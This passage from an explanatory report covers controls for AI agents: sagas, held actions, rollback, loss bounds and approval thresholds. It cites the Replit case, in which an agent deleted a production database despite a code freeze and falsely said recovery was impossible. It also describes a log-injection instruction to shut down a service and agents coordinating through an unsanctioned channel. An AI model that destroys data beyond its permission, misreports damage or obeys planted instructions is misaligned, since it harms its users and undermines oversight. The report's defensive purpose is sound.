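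The experiments used only a few artificial files and records, and nobody edited the data during recovery. The results are good evidence that these losses can happen, but not of how often they happen.

### Sagas: a compensation for every step

An agent's task often involves several changes, and a failure partway through can leave only some of them in place. A database can avoid this by treating the changes as one transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. This is impractical when a task lasts for hours or involves several companies' systems, because each system would have to lock its records until the others had finished.

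Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in 1987, which they called a saga. It divides a long transaction into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating action. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the steps as T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and the compensations as C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

to reverse the completed steps, starting with the latest.

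For example, a customer might exchange a jacket for one that costs $15 more. The shop reserves the new jacket, charges the $15, books a courier and emails a confirmation. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the $15 and then cancels the reservation. The shop sends the email last because no action can compensate for it.

Compensating for an action doesn't quite restore what would have happened without it. Another customer may have seen the jacket as sold out and bought one elsewhere. A compensation can also fail, or run twice and refund $30. Because it is itself an action, it needs its own allow-list entry and cap.

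Chang and Geng apply sagas to groups of language-model agents. Their system records what each step did, how to compensate for it and which other steps depend on it, so that it can reverse the right steps after a failure. They tested it on planning problems, such as coordinating travel for a Thanksgiving dinner, so the results provide little evidence about reversing real payments.

### Holding actions until the task is complete

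Sagas don't help with a step that has no compensating action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats actions differently depending on whether it can reverse or delay them. It runs reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It can delay some local changes until the end of the task. It also queues irreversible actions, such as emails, tells the agent they are queued, and carries them out only if the task completes.

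The researchers ran 500 trials in which a task failed and its email should never have gone out. The causes of failure included tool errors, timeouts and outdated information.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with email mislabelled as reversible | 300 |
| Atomix, with email labelled correctly | 0 |

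Every method also delivered 500 valid emails in a separate check, so Atomix didn't avoid sending wrong emails by blocking everything. Two other methods that held the email also sent none wrongly, which suggests that holding the email matters more than the rest of Atomix's design. The mislabelled version shows how much the result depends on describing each tool correctly.

Atomix holds an action only until the task has finished and no earlier conflicting work remains. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy and every step runs without error, Atomix will release the wrong refund. An operator can add a content check before release, but Atomix doesn't provide one. It also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or both don't, since the first may take effect before the second fails.

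*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar outbox with a private copy of the agent's files. The agent works on the copy, and its changes reach the real folder only after a check of the whole task. Before then, Cordon can undo the task by discarding the copy. The paper compares this method with common Git commands in 15 trials based on five scripted failures.

| Method | Typical number of leftover differences | Trials in which work could resume |
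|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Cleaning removed most of these but didn't restore changed file permissions. There were only five scripted failures, so the counts are better evidence of what Git can miss than of how often it fails in practice. Once an action has left Cordon's outbox, Cordon can only keep a record for audit or compensation.

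### Restoring the agent does not undo its actions

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of an agent's state and return to one after a crash. In one of Atomix's tests, where 30% of tool calls on a customer-service benchmark had a fault, 16 of 30 tasks ended cleanly with checkpoints, about as many as the 17 with Atomix. But a checkpoint doesn't include the records of outside services, such as a bank.

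*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500 under a newly generated reference number. Bob's receipt service then returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no record of paying. It pays again under a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a separate transfer.

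In the researchers' test, all ten trials that restored a checkpoint led to a duplicate payment, while none of the ten trials without a restore did. They used simulated services and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test shows how the failure happens but doesn't measure how often it would. The researchers also found user complaints about repeated or leftover effects, including emails sent twice and repeated charges, for all 12 frameworks they surveyed, which suggests that the failure also happens outside the laboratory.

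Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. In the researchers' second example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. An employee then returns the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both trials where the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals.

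The proposed remedy is to record irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a model compares each new call with the record. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the agent receives the earlier result and the new call doesn't run. If the recipient or amount has changed, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The researchers haven't built or tested this, and the model could misjudge the comparison. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks handle saving and resuming, and offers a similar fix for the software that stores checkpoints.

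The refund desk can use a simpler method because its actions are uniform. The gateway, not the agent, should give each refund a reference number based on the order and the claim. A retry will then have the same number, so the payment service can detect the duplicate.

### A four-hour hold on refunds

The shop can make refunds easier to reverse by waiting four hours before sending them to the payment service. The agent still decides at once, but the gateway places the refund in a queue. At the usual rate, the queue contains about 333 refunds worth a total of $13,333.

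During those four hours, the shop can cancel a wrong refund by itself and lose no money. This may not count as exact restoration if the agent has already told the customer "your $60 is on its way", because the customer may have made plans for the money. The agent can avoid that promise by saying that the shop has received the request and will confirm it within four hours. The confirmation should go out only when the payment does.

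The queue needs a few rules of its own:

- A refund counts towards the caps when it enters the queue. If it counted only on payment, a faulty agent could fill the queue for four hours without reaching any cap. Cancelling a refund frees its share of the allowance.
- The gateway repeats its checks before paying each refund, as with any queued action.
- A circuit breaker stops payments from the queue as well as new refunds. Otherwise, the shop would keep paying refunds it already suspects while people look for the fault.

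After the hold, the shop has to ask for the money back. Suppose contacting a customer takes ten minutes of staff time at $20 an hour, which costs $3.33, and one customer in four returns the money. The shop then recovers an average of $10 on a $40 refund, so asking is worthwhile. On a $10 refund it would recover an average of $2.50, which is less than the cost of asking. The average $30 it doesn't recover on a $40 refund is the kind of loss counted in Mohammadi's shared budget.

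Asking for money back can also do harm, because a reviewer may be wrong about the refund and the shop would then be accusing an honest customer. Charging the card again without asking would make the harm worse, so a person should approve any attempt to reclaim money.

A hold helps only with mistakes that someone finds before it ends, so the shop has to consider how long mistakes take to find when it sets the hold's length. A hold also makes every honest customer wait. A four-hour hold is probably acceptable for a card refund, which often takes days to appear on a statement anyway, but it would make an email saying the courier is outside useless.

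### The Replit database deletion

An agent can mislead people about whether recovery is possible, as an incident in July 2025 showed. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change.

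According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. In his posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that it also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which is consistent with Lemkin running the rollback himself.

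The agent's claim also contradicted Replit's documentation. According to the passage quoted in The Stack, a rollback included "any database changes". If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore. After an incident like this, people should check the backups directly, because the agent's account of the damage may be unreliable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". NDTV reports that Masad said the company had backups and a one-click restore for the agent's mistakes. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating development databases from production ones, and SaaStr later reported that the new system restricted the agent to development databases by default.

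The recovery procedure has changed since then. Replit's *Data recovery* page lists separate methods for development and production databases. Rolling back an application no longer changes any database by default, and the user has to select the development database to include it. Production databases have their own point-in-time restore, which covers the past 7 or 28 days, depending on the plan. This restore doesn't revert the application, so an older database could run with newer code written for a different structure.

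Recovery can itself be hard to reverse. When a customer restores a scheduled Replit backup, Replit keeps the replaced data, but the customer needs its support staff to get that data back. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, choosing the wrong backup would be closer to R3 than R1. It is therefore safer, where the service allows it, to restore into a separate copy and inspect the result before replacing anything.

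### What a recovery drill should measure

Lemkin didn't know that his rollback worked until after he needed it. Published research offers other operators little reassurance that theirs will work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on agents that help run computer networks and IT services. None of the 13 operational systems it covered had demonstrated a rollback that anyone had independently assessed.

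Eight of those systems only read data, so they had nothing to roll back. The other five could propose or make limited changes, and four of them did make changes in tests or in an operational setting. But no study followed a change from proposal through independent checking and execution to a complete rollback. This is evidence that tests are missing, not that rollbacks fail. Some companies may run such tests without publishing the results, since many systems inside companies are poorly documented, according to the survey.

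An operator can fill the gap with a recovery drill, making mistakes on purpose and then following its recovery procedure. The refund shop could use a test copy of its systems with realistic orders and the payment step disconnected. It would place 50 wrong refunds in the queue among ordinary ones and put wrong phone numbers on 20 accounts. It would then correct five of those numbers, as customers might, before asking the person on call to carry out the recovery.

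| Measure | At the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Completeness | How many of the 50 refunds the person cancels, and how many of the 15 remaining phone numbers they restore |
| Time | How long recovery takes from the first report to the last correction |
| Damage to good work | How many genuine refunds the person cancels, and how many of the five corrected numbers they overwrite |
| Repeated actions | How many refunds the system would pay twice after a restart |
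| Remaining loss | How much money the shop would not get back, plus the cost of staff time |

The time should include working out which actions were wrong, because that may take longer than reversing them. If software starts the rollback automatically, the drill should also measure how often the software responds to a real fault and how often it reverses good work after a false alarm.

The person on call shouldn't depend on the agent for help, since the shop may have shut it down. The drill should also begin with the same emergency stop the shop would use in a real incident, to check that rollback still works afterward. If the shop stops refunds by revoking the gateway's payment credential, and cancellations use that credential too, the stop would also disable the rollback.

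A single successful drill is weak evidence that rollback works. By the rule used for clean samples, 50 successful cancellations would put the failure rate below about 6%, but only if they were independent. Cancellations in the same drill rely on the same software, password and person, so an expired password would make them all fail. Five drills of ten refunds each, on different days and with different staff, would reveal more than a single drill of 50.

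The shop should repeat the drill when it changes its payment provider or database, or when a supplier changes its recovery tools, as Replit did. If a drill fails, the shop should treat the affected actions as irreversible until it has fixed the procedure and passed a new drill.

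## How the controls trade off against one another in production

With all five controls on the refund agent at once, the shop can work out the most money that a single fault could cost.

Suppose that every refund the agent issues after midnight is wrong. The cap lets at most $6,000 an hour into the queue, where each refund waits four hours before the shop pays it, so the first wrong payment goes out at 4 a.m. At 8 a.m. someone notices the fault and stops all payments. By then the shop has paid up to $24,000 in refunds that entered the queue between midnight and 4 a.m., but it can still cancel up to $24,000 in refunds that entered later.

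In general, let *C* be the hourly cap, *D* the detection delay, counted from the first wrong refund, and *H* the length of the hold. If D is longer than H, then

unrecoverable loss ≤ C × (D − H)

and otherwise the loss is zero. Here the bound is $6,000 × (8 − 4) = $24,000. A part of an hour counts as a whole one, because a rolling cap allows the agent to spend an hour's allowance in one burst. If the fault lasted eight and a half hours, the bound would be $30,000. For longer faults the daily cap takes over, so a fault that runs for 24 hours can cost at most $100,000, not $120,000.

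A fault would reach the bound only if it filled the whole cap with wrong refunds and went unnoticed for eight hours, which is unlikely because reaching the cap prompts an investigation. A thief who takes only the $2,667 an hour that honest customers leave unused could get $10,667 over the four unprotected hours. The misread returns policy, which makes one refund in ten wrong, costs only $333 an hour, but people may take much longer to notice it. After three days it would have cost $22,667, nearly as much as the worst eight-hour fault.

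### Who pays for a smaller loss

The shop can reduce the bound by changing any of the three numbers.

| Change | New bound | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the hourly cap from $6,000 to $4,000 | $16,000 | Customers whose refunds wait in busy hours |
| Detect the fault in six hours instead of eight | $12,000 | The shop, mostly in wages |
| Hold refunds for six hours instead of four | $12,000 | Every customer who is owed a refund |

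A $4,000 cap would often stop legitimate refunds. Even if every refund were exactly $40, chance variation would push demand above the cap in about 24 hours of each month, and someone would have to investigate each time. The lower cap also makes it easier to disrupt the shop. In a normal hour, $667 of false claims would be enough to reach it, compared with $2,667 for the higher cap.

Detecting faults faster is expensive if it depends on people being at work. With one eight-hour shift, a fault that starts as the reviewer goes home runs for 16 hours before anyone looks and could cost the shop $72,000. Two shifts reduce the gap to eight hours. A third would cost $160 a day, or $58,400 a year. Even if it brought every detection within the four-hour hold, it would save at most $24,000 per fault, so the shop would need at least three such faults a year to recover the wages. An automatic alert to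 someone on call costs far less, but it works only for faults that trigger an alert.

A longer hold looks like the best option for refunds. Extending it from four hours to eight would bring the bound to zero without another reviewer, but 2,000 customers a day would wait four hours longer for their money. If one in 100 of them contacted the shop about the refund, and each reply took five minutes, the extra work would cost $33 a day. The comparison would be different for an agent that books couriers or fixes broken servers, where a delay can defeat the purpose of the action.

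The shop can also loosen one control while tightening another. Before a sale, it could raise the cap to $8,000 and lengthen the hold to five hours, which would leave the bound at $24,000.

### When the bound fails

The detection delay is the least certain of the three numbers, because the shop sets the cap and the hold but can only estimate how long people will take to notice a fault. Suppose reviewers check 100 refunds a day, spread evenly around the clock, and recognise half of the wrong ones. If a fault affects one refund in ten, there is about an 18% chance that they will take more than eight hours to find it. The shop should calculate the bound from a delay that it expects to exceed only rarely, because the average delay would make the bound misleadingly low.

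The bound must also cover the time between noticing a fault and the last payment leaving the queue. If the reviewer who notices the fault takes an hour to find a manager with authority to halt payments, the bound rises by $6,000.

The formula also covers only money that passes through the cap and the hold. If a developer lets the agent issue gift cards, replacement goods or discount codes and forgets to count them in the total, the bound leaves out what the agent gives away through them. Refunds that a person approves may also bypass the agent's cap, in which case the $24,000 limit doesn't apply to a fraudster who fools the reviewer.

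Finally, the shop has to cancel the right refunds. On an ordinary day the queue holds about 333 refunds, and checking each for five minutes would take nearly 28 hours. A manager facing many complaints may release the whole queue, and then the shop pays the wrong refunds too. If the fault has a clear cause, such as a misread time limit, software can pick out the affected orders quickly. Sorting false claims from true ones takes much longer, and honest customers have to wait.

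### What each control does about each failure

The bound says nothing about harms other than lost money, and it doesn't show which control stops a particular kind of fault. The table below compares five kinds of failure at the refund desk:

- a wrong but permitted action, such as a refund for a parcel that did arrive;
- many small errors, such as those from the misread returns policy;
- a novel error, such as a database change that makes the agent treat every exchange as a return, so that customers receive both a new jacket and their money;
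- disclosure, such as an email that contains another customer's orders;
- deliberate manipulation, such as a thief who makes claims through several accounts or plants instructions in a message.

| Failure | Allow-list | Caps | Exception triggers | Sampled review | Rollback path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but permitted action | No effect | Limit the loss to $150 | Prevent it if a record contradicts the claim | Detects it if selected | Repairs it during the hold, seldom afterwards |
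| Many small errors | No effect | Little effect below normal demand | Detect them once a daily count moves | Detects them, usually within a day | Repairs those still in the queue |
| Novel error | Prevents it if it needs an unlisted tool or recipient | Limit the loss | Detect it if it changes a count or looks odd to the classifier | Detects it if it is common | Repairs it during the hold |
| Disclosure | Prevents most cases through ownership and recipient rules | Limit the number of emails, not the damage | Prevent some cases before sending | Detects it too late | Can't repair it after delivery |
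| Deliberate manipulation | Prevents payment to a stranger's card | Limit the loss per account | Prevent some attempts | Detects some, because thieves can't predict the selection | Repairs it during the hold, seldom afterwards |

Disclosure is the only row in which nothing helps after the action has taken effect, so the shop should accept more wrongly blocked emails than wrongly blocked refunds. It could hold emails that contain order details for a few minutes while a program checks that every order number belongs to the recipient.

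When the errors are many and small, by contrast, money spent on reviewers does more good than a stricter list or a lower cap. No control in that row stops the first wrong refund, because each wrong refund looks like an ordinary one, so the shop can limit the damage only by finding the pattern early.

The entries would differ for other agents. A coding agent that works on a version-controlled copy can reverse most of its edits, so its operator can rely more on rollback and less on prevention. For an agent that sends messages to the public, the last column would be almost empty.

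### How one control depends on another

Sampled review can prevent a loss only if reviewers report before the undo period ends. If the shop reviews the previous week's refunds every Monday, the agent could apply the misread policy for seven days and issue $56,000 in wrong refunds. The review would still stop next week's losses, but it could recover only the last $1,333 because customers would already have the rest.

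Reviewers could instead sample refunds still in the queue. At about four reviews an hour, they would check 17 during a four-hour hold. If one refund in ten is wrong and reviewers recognise half of those, they have about a 58% chance of finding the fault before the shop pays any of them. This works only while reviewers are on duty, so their hours matter as well as the number of reviews. Reviewers also need to check data while it can still be restored. If a host keeps 28 days of restore points, as Replit does on some plans, a review that finds a corrupted record five weeks after the damage is too late to use them.

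The controls also compete for the same people. At five minutes per case, the shop's daily workload looks like this, if the allow-list wrongly refuses 1% of refunds:

| Work | Cases | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds over $150 or to a new account | 20 | 1 h 40 min |
| Refunds the allow-list wrongly refused | 20 | 1 h 40 min |
| Classifier alarms | 13 | 1 h 5 min |
| Random sample | 100 | 8 h 20 min |
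| Total | 153 | 12 h 45 min |

Approving all 2,000 refunds at 30 seconds each would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, so bounded autonomy saves the shop less than four hours a day. The main benefits are that reviewers can spend five minutes instead of 30 seconds on each case they review, and only 53 customers have to wait for a decision.

Tighter limits can remove that advantage. Suppose the shop lowers the threshold for human approval from $150 to $75, and 200 refunds a day exceed it or go to a new account. Reviewers then have to decide 233 cases a day instead of 53. If the shop hires nobody and keeps the sample at 100, reviewers have about 68 seconds per case and are likely to go back to approving refunds without checking them properly.

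The sample would probably shrink first, because no customer is waiting for its result. Even if the cases that need a decision doubled to 106, the extra 53 would displace 53 sample reviews and leave 47. Finding a fault of a given size would then take about twice as long on average. A stricter threshold meant to reduce losses can therefore increase them, because it delays the discovery of errors among the refunds that still go through.

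Some limits add no work for the reviewers. A refusal that names the card to use needs no person, and neither does a hold. When the shop wants to tighten a limit, it should first look for a rule that directs the agent to a permitted alternative. It should also reserve staff hours for reviewing the sample and keep them from being used on the approval queue.

### Failures with a common cause

The controls are less independent than their separate columns make them look. At the shop, the allow-list, caps, triggers and hold all run in one gateway, so an update that makes the gateway pass every call would disable all four at once. Sampled review wouldn't reliably catch the problem if reviewers sample from the gateway's log, because a payment that bypassed the gateway wouldn't appear there. They should sample from the payment provider's statement and investigate any refund that the gateway didn't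 record.

Adding a second limit in another system helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose the gateway and the payment provider each fail to stop one in 100 oversized refunds. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one in 10,000. But if someone copies the same wrong limit into both systems, they fail together. If shared causes like this make both fail on one in 200, the combined failure rate is at least 50 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

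Podala Narasimha builds this kind of duplication into a design for agents that manage Kubernetes. In one scenario, an attacker writes an instruction in a log entry for any agent that reads it to free up capacity by shutting down the checkout service. One agent reads the logs but can't change anything, and passes a summary to a second agent that plans changes. If the second agent still proposes the shutdown, the gateway blocks it. If the gateway is misconfigured, the Kubernetes API server, which handles every change to the system, blocks the shutdown under a similar rule. The server's rule works even if an agent has stolen a credential and contacts the server directly.

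The paper also proposes testing each layer with the ones above it switched off. The refund shop could do this in a test copy by disabling the gateway's cap, submitting a $200 refund and seeing whether the payment provider refuses it. Without this test, the shop might not notice that the provider's limit has never worked, because the gateway blocks over-limit refunds first.

Controls that look separate can also fail together if they share a credential. If one password lets the gateway issue refunds, change caps and delete log entries, anyone who steals it can raise the caps, take the money and delete the record of the theft. The shop needs a different credential for each of these jobs.

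The agent may be able to change a limit indirectly. Suppose the shop exempts trusted customers from the $300 cap and stores the exemption as a line in the delivery notes. The refund agent can edit those notes, so a customer could persuade it to add the line. Podala Narasimha describes the same danger in Kubernetes, where an agent that can edit its own part of the system might widen its access by changing a label on its account. The remedy is to have a separate team manage the setting that grants the access. Before letting an agent edit a field, an operator should check whether any control reads it.

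Limits set for each agent can also miss what a group does together. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, investigators found that in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated through an unsanctioned channel, and that about 700 of roughly 1,200 attacked the software company Hugging Face. Operators therefore need some limits and alerts that cover the whole group, including the files and message boards its members can use to communicate.

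Agents may also share a fault because they share a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and finds that almost all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. An outage or a faulty update could therefore affect many products on the same day. An organization that uses one company's model as agent, classifier and grader has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its fixed rules and human reviewers would keep working through a faulty update, which is a good reason not to replace them all with models.

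### What companies report about delay, staffing and upkeep

Companies have published very little about how these controls work together in production. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three Anthropic customers that use the automated check in Claude Code. Anthropic published the accounts to promote the product, and they rest mainly on interviews with employees who like it.

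Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, had built a substitute before Anthropic released its check. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person through Slack. The remaining 10% can still be too much to review. If the refund agent sent 200 of its 2,000 daily refunds to people, careful review at five minutes each would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, as long as spending 30 seconds on all 2,000.

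Zhou now sometimes leaves agents working overnight. One ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, or proposed code changes. A seven-hour delay in review matters little for these, because they take effect only when someone accepts them. It matters more for actions the agent takes directly, such as deleting files. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents.

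Vorwerck also reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure doesn't measure how long errors last, but errors can go undetected for longer if a developer checks the work only when the agent stops.

Gusto, the payroll company, adds a proxy in front of the classifier. The proxy handles traffic between the company's agents and their tools, restricting the tools and inspecting the prompts. One engineer there still checks every tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. The account doesn't include the staff time spent on the classifier's denials.

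At Garner Health, where every employee has Claude Code, the main problem is keeping many people's setups consistent. Evan Magnussen, who manages its engineering platform, says the classifier has needed little adjustment, though he configured it not to approve messages to other people. Teams that handle the company's core intellectual property have made it stricter or more permissive for their own work. Magnussen says it would be "very dangerous" for everyone to build their own workflows without telemetry, the automatic collection of usage data.

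In each account, someone keeps certain actions out of automatic approval. Zhou reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out, Gusto's engineer checks infrastructure changes, and Magnussen excludes messages. Most of these actions are hard to undo or immediately affect someone else, which fits the reasoning about reversibility. But these are the choices of a few users, and none of the three companies reports how many errors got through, how long people took to find them or how often anyone had to reverse one.

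Overseeing a bank's customer-service agent cost far more than running the model, according to a McKinsey finding cited in The Business Times piece. This is still the clearest production evidence on staffing, and it suggests that the cost of reviewers' time, rather than the price of the model, will usually decide how tight an operator can afford to make its limits. But the finding covers only one agent, and oversight costs at another company could be very different.

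The AI Agent Index gives a broader view of whether customers can stop an agent at all. Staufer and colleagues looked at public documents available by the end of 2025 and corresponded with developers, but didn't test the products. They found:

- 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them;
- four ran autonomously without a documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n;
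- 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit;
- some business platforms could stop only all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

A control may exist even if it isn't documented, and products may have changed since the survey. Only four developers gave substantive comments on their entries. Still, the results give buyers good reason to test the stop button before relying on it.

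The lack of a selective stop can also raise the loss bound, because a manager who suspects a fault will probably wait for more evidence if halting refunds also means halting order lookups and every other agent. Each extra hour of waiting could cost the refund shop $6,000. A stop that affects only refunds disrupts less if used by mistake, so people can use it sooner.

### Recommended designs without published results

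Podala Narasimha's architecture is more complete than anything in the customer accounts, but it is an untested design. One of the experiments the paper proposes would measure how many approvals each level of autonomy generates per incident and how long people take to answer them, which would help show whether tight limits bring back approval fatigue.

Under this design, an agent in production needs no approval to use tools that read data or propose changes, because a person later decides whether to accept each proposal. It needs approval before making direct changes, and the system refuses deletions altogether. Offering a proposal tool alongside every tool that makes direct changes gives the agent something useful to do after a refusal.

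According to the paper, one drawback of the layers is that they create many separate policies, which can become inconsistent as different teams edit them. The refund shop would have the same problem if someone lowered the gateway's refund limit to $100 and forgot the $150 limit at the payment provider. The shop should test both limits after every change, with one refund just below the intended limit and another just above it.

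Rules also have to change as the agent's work changes. In the Business Times piece, a senior leader at a global bank was asked whether an agent's mandate could be adjusted in real time as conditions changed, and called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. An organization can prepare a few settings in advance, such as a lower cap and a longer hold for suspected fraud, so that the person on call doesn't have to design them during the incident.

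The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has backed a similar arrangement for finance. On 3 July 2026 it published a white paper with banks and technology firms on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law-firm summary, every proposed action goes through four components before it runs:

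1. The agent identity component checks that the action comes from a registered agent.
2. The controls repository supplies the rules that apply, drawn from law, company policy, product terms and the user's instructions.
3. The disposition engine checks the action against those rules and resolves it to one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
4. The audit log keeps a record of each decision that people can add to but can't alter without leaving evidence.

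An allow-list and caps would fit in the controls repository, and the disposition engine works like a set of exception triggers. None of the four components reviews a sample of completed actions or reverses a wrong one, although the log would give reviewers the records they need. A bank that adopted only these components would still have to arrange its own sampling and rollback. It would also want a limit outside the checkpoint, for the same reason the refund shop wants one outside its gateway.

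SAFR imposes no obligations. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and doesn't anticipate future guidance. Rajah & Tann Asia lists uses in payments, wealth management and client service, but gives no error rates, detection delays or losses for them. The framework is therefore evidence of what a regulator and several large institutions consider sensible, but not of how well it works.

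MAS has released an open-source version of it for the industry to experiment with, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, also warned that customers' agents could move money faster and for smaller gains, affecting banks' liquidity. A cap on each customer wouldn't prevent this if many agents moved money at once, so a bank would also need to monitor the total.

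A bank also has to know whose agent it is dealing with before it can apply a per-customer cap. Chia said in November 2026 that banks can't yet tell whether an agent has its customer's full authorisation or is following its instructions (The Straits Times, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*). MAS plans a shared "know your agent" protocol so that banks can find out whom an agent represents, what it may do and how reliable it is.

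Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), advises against ever giving an agent standing access to anything where it could do damage it can't undo, and against running every big decision through a single model (*Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, The Business Times, 2026). The first rule would stop the refund desk's agent from paying refunds immediately, but probably not from adding them to a queue that the shop can cancel.

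## Granting, widening and withdrawing bounded autonomy

The shop has so far sent every refund over $150 to a person for approval. Suppose it now wants the agent to pay refunds of $150 to $300 without approval, as long as the money goes to the original card. There are about 15 of these a day, averaging $220. The shop has to decide what evidence would justify the change and what would later make it withdraw that permission.

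### What a class needs to qualify

The class needs a boundary that software can check, such as "refunds of $150 to $300, on the customer's own order, to the card that paid." A boundary like "routine larger refunds" doesn't work because no gateway can check whether a refund is routine.

The shop also needs a record for that class alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that the same agent can safely replace passwords. The agent's 60,000 small refunds a month are similarly weak evidence about larger ones, which probably attract more determined fraud. The record should include each proposal, the reviewer's decision, any correction and what happened afterwards. It should also include rejected and abandoned proposals, because a list of completed actions leaves out many of the worst proposals.

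Someone has to define success as well. A restart command may finish without an error while the service stays down. For a refund, success should mean that the shop owed the money, not just that the payment went through.

The shop should use its costs to set a tolerated failure rate before it looks at the results. If one customer in four returns a wrong refund, each wrong refund of $220 costs the shop $165 on average. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong refunds saves an average of $82.50 per wrong refund the agent proposes, and each five-minute review costs $1.67. Reviewing every refund therefore saves money only if more than about 2% of them are wrong, so 2% is a reasonable limit.

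Finally, the shop has to test all five controls on the new class, since tests on small refunds may not carry over:

- The allow-list should refuse a $250 refund to a different card.
- The cap should accept $299 and refuse $301. One $300 refund now uses a customer's whole allowance for 30 days.
- The circuit breaker should count denials in the new class.
- The random sample needs a separate quota for the class, because reviewing 5% of 15 refunds means less than one a day.
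- The recovery drill should include refunds of this size.

If the hourly cap stays at $6,000 and the new refunds count towards it, the bound of $24,000 for an eight-hour fault doesn't change.

### When approvals and reversals rise together

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an agent can become eligible to act without approval after four weeks in which people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. It must also pass a security check, have no critical incidents and get sign-off from its owners. The framework's list of criteria calls the 95% figure "accuracy", but acceptance and accuracy are different measures, and one can rise while the other falls.

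Suppose that each month the agent proposes 450 of the larger refunds, and 22 of them are wrong. The reviewers are careful at first and then get used to approving.

| Month | Approved unchanged | Wrong refunds the reviewers stopped | Wrong refunds approved, then cancelled or reclaimed | Reversal rate among approved refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405 (90%) | 18 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 423 (94%) | 14 | 8 | 1.9% |
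| 3 | 441 (98%) | 4 | 18 | 4.1% |

By the third month the agent meets the 95% criterion, although it hasn't improved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a rise in both approval and rollback rates as an argument against promotion. The first month's reversal rate is also misleading. It is only 1.0% because reviewers stopped most of the errors. Without them, 4.9% of the refunds would have been wrong, more than twice what the shop tolerates.

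Corrections can hide a problem in the same way. If a reviewer approves every database query after correcting which customer it applies to, the approval rate is 100%, but an unsupervised agent would make that mistake every time. The shop therefore has to count a material correction as a failure. It should also record faults found later against the original refund, or a refund found to be wrong six weeks afterwards will still count as a success.

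Little evidence supports the 95% figure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* traces a similar threshold to one practitioner's article, which reports no measurements supporting it. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which would meet the criterion, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that the company showed them.

### Why ten clean approvals are too few

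Some systems count consecutive approvals instead. Taneja and Weber examine the rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals in a row. An agent that fails 25.9% of the time has a 5% chance of ten successes in a row, since 0.741^10 is about 0.05. So at 95% confidence, ten clean approvals rule out only failure rates above about 26%, which is an upper limit. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh action fails is one in 12, or 8.3%.

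Taneja and Weber propose using the zero-failure bound from sampling to set the required run of consecutive approvals, based on the failure rate the operator can tolerate. Under their rule, the count resets to zero whenever a person rejects an action, so completing a run usually takes many more approvals than the run contains.

| Tolerated failure rate | Proposed action classes | Clean approvals in a row | Expected approvals to get there |
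|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Documentation, tests, reading, managing issues | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | Ordinary shell commands, boilerplate code, screen interaction | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | Business logic, software dependencies, merges, typed input | 149 | 965 |
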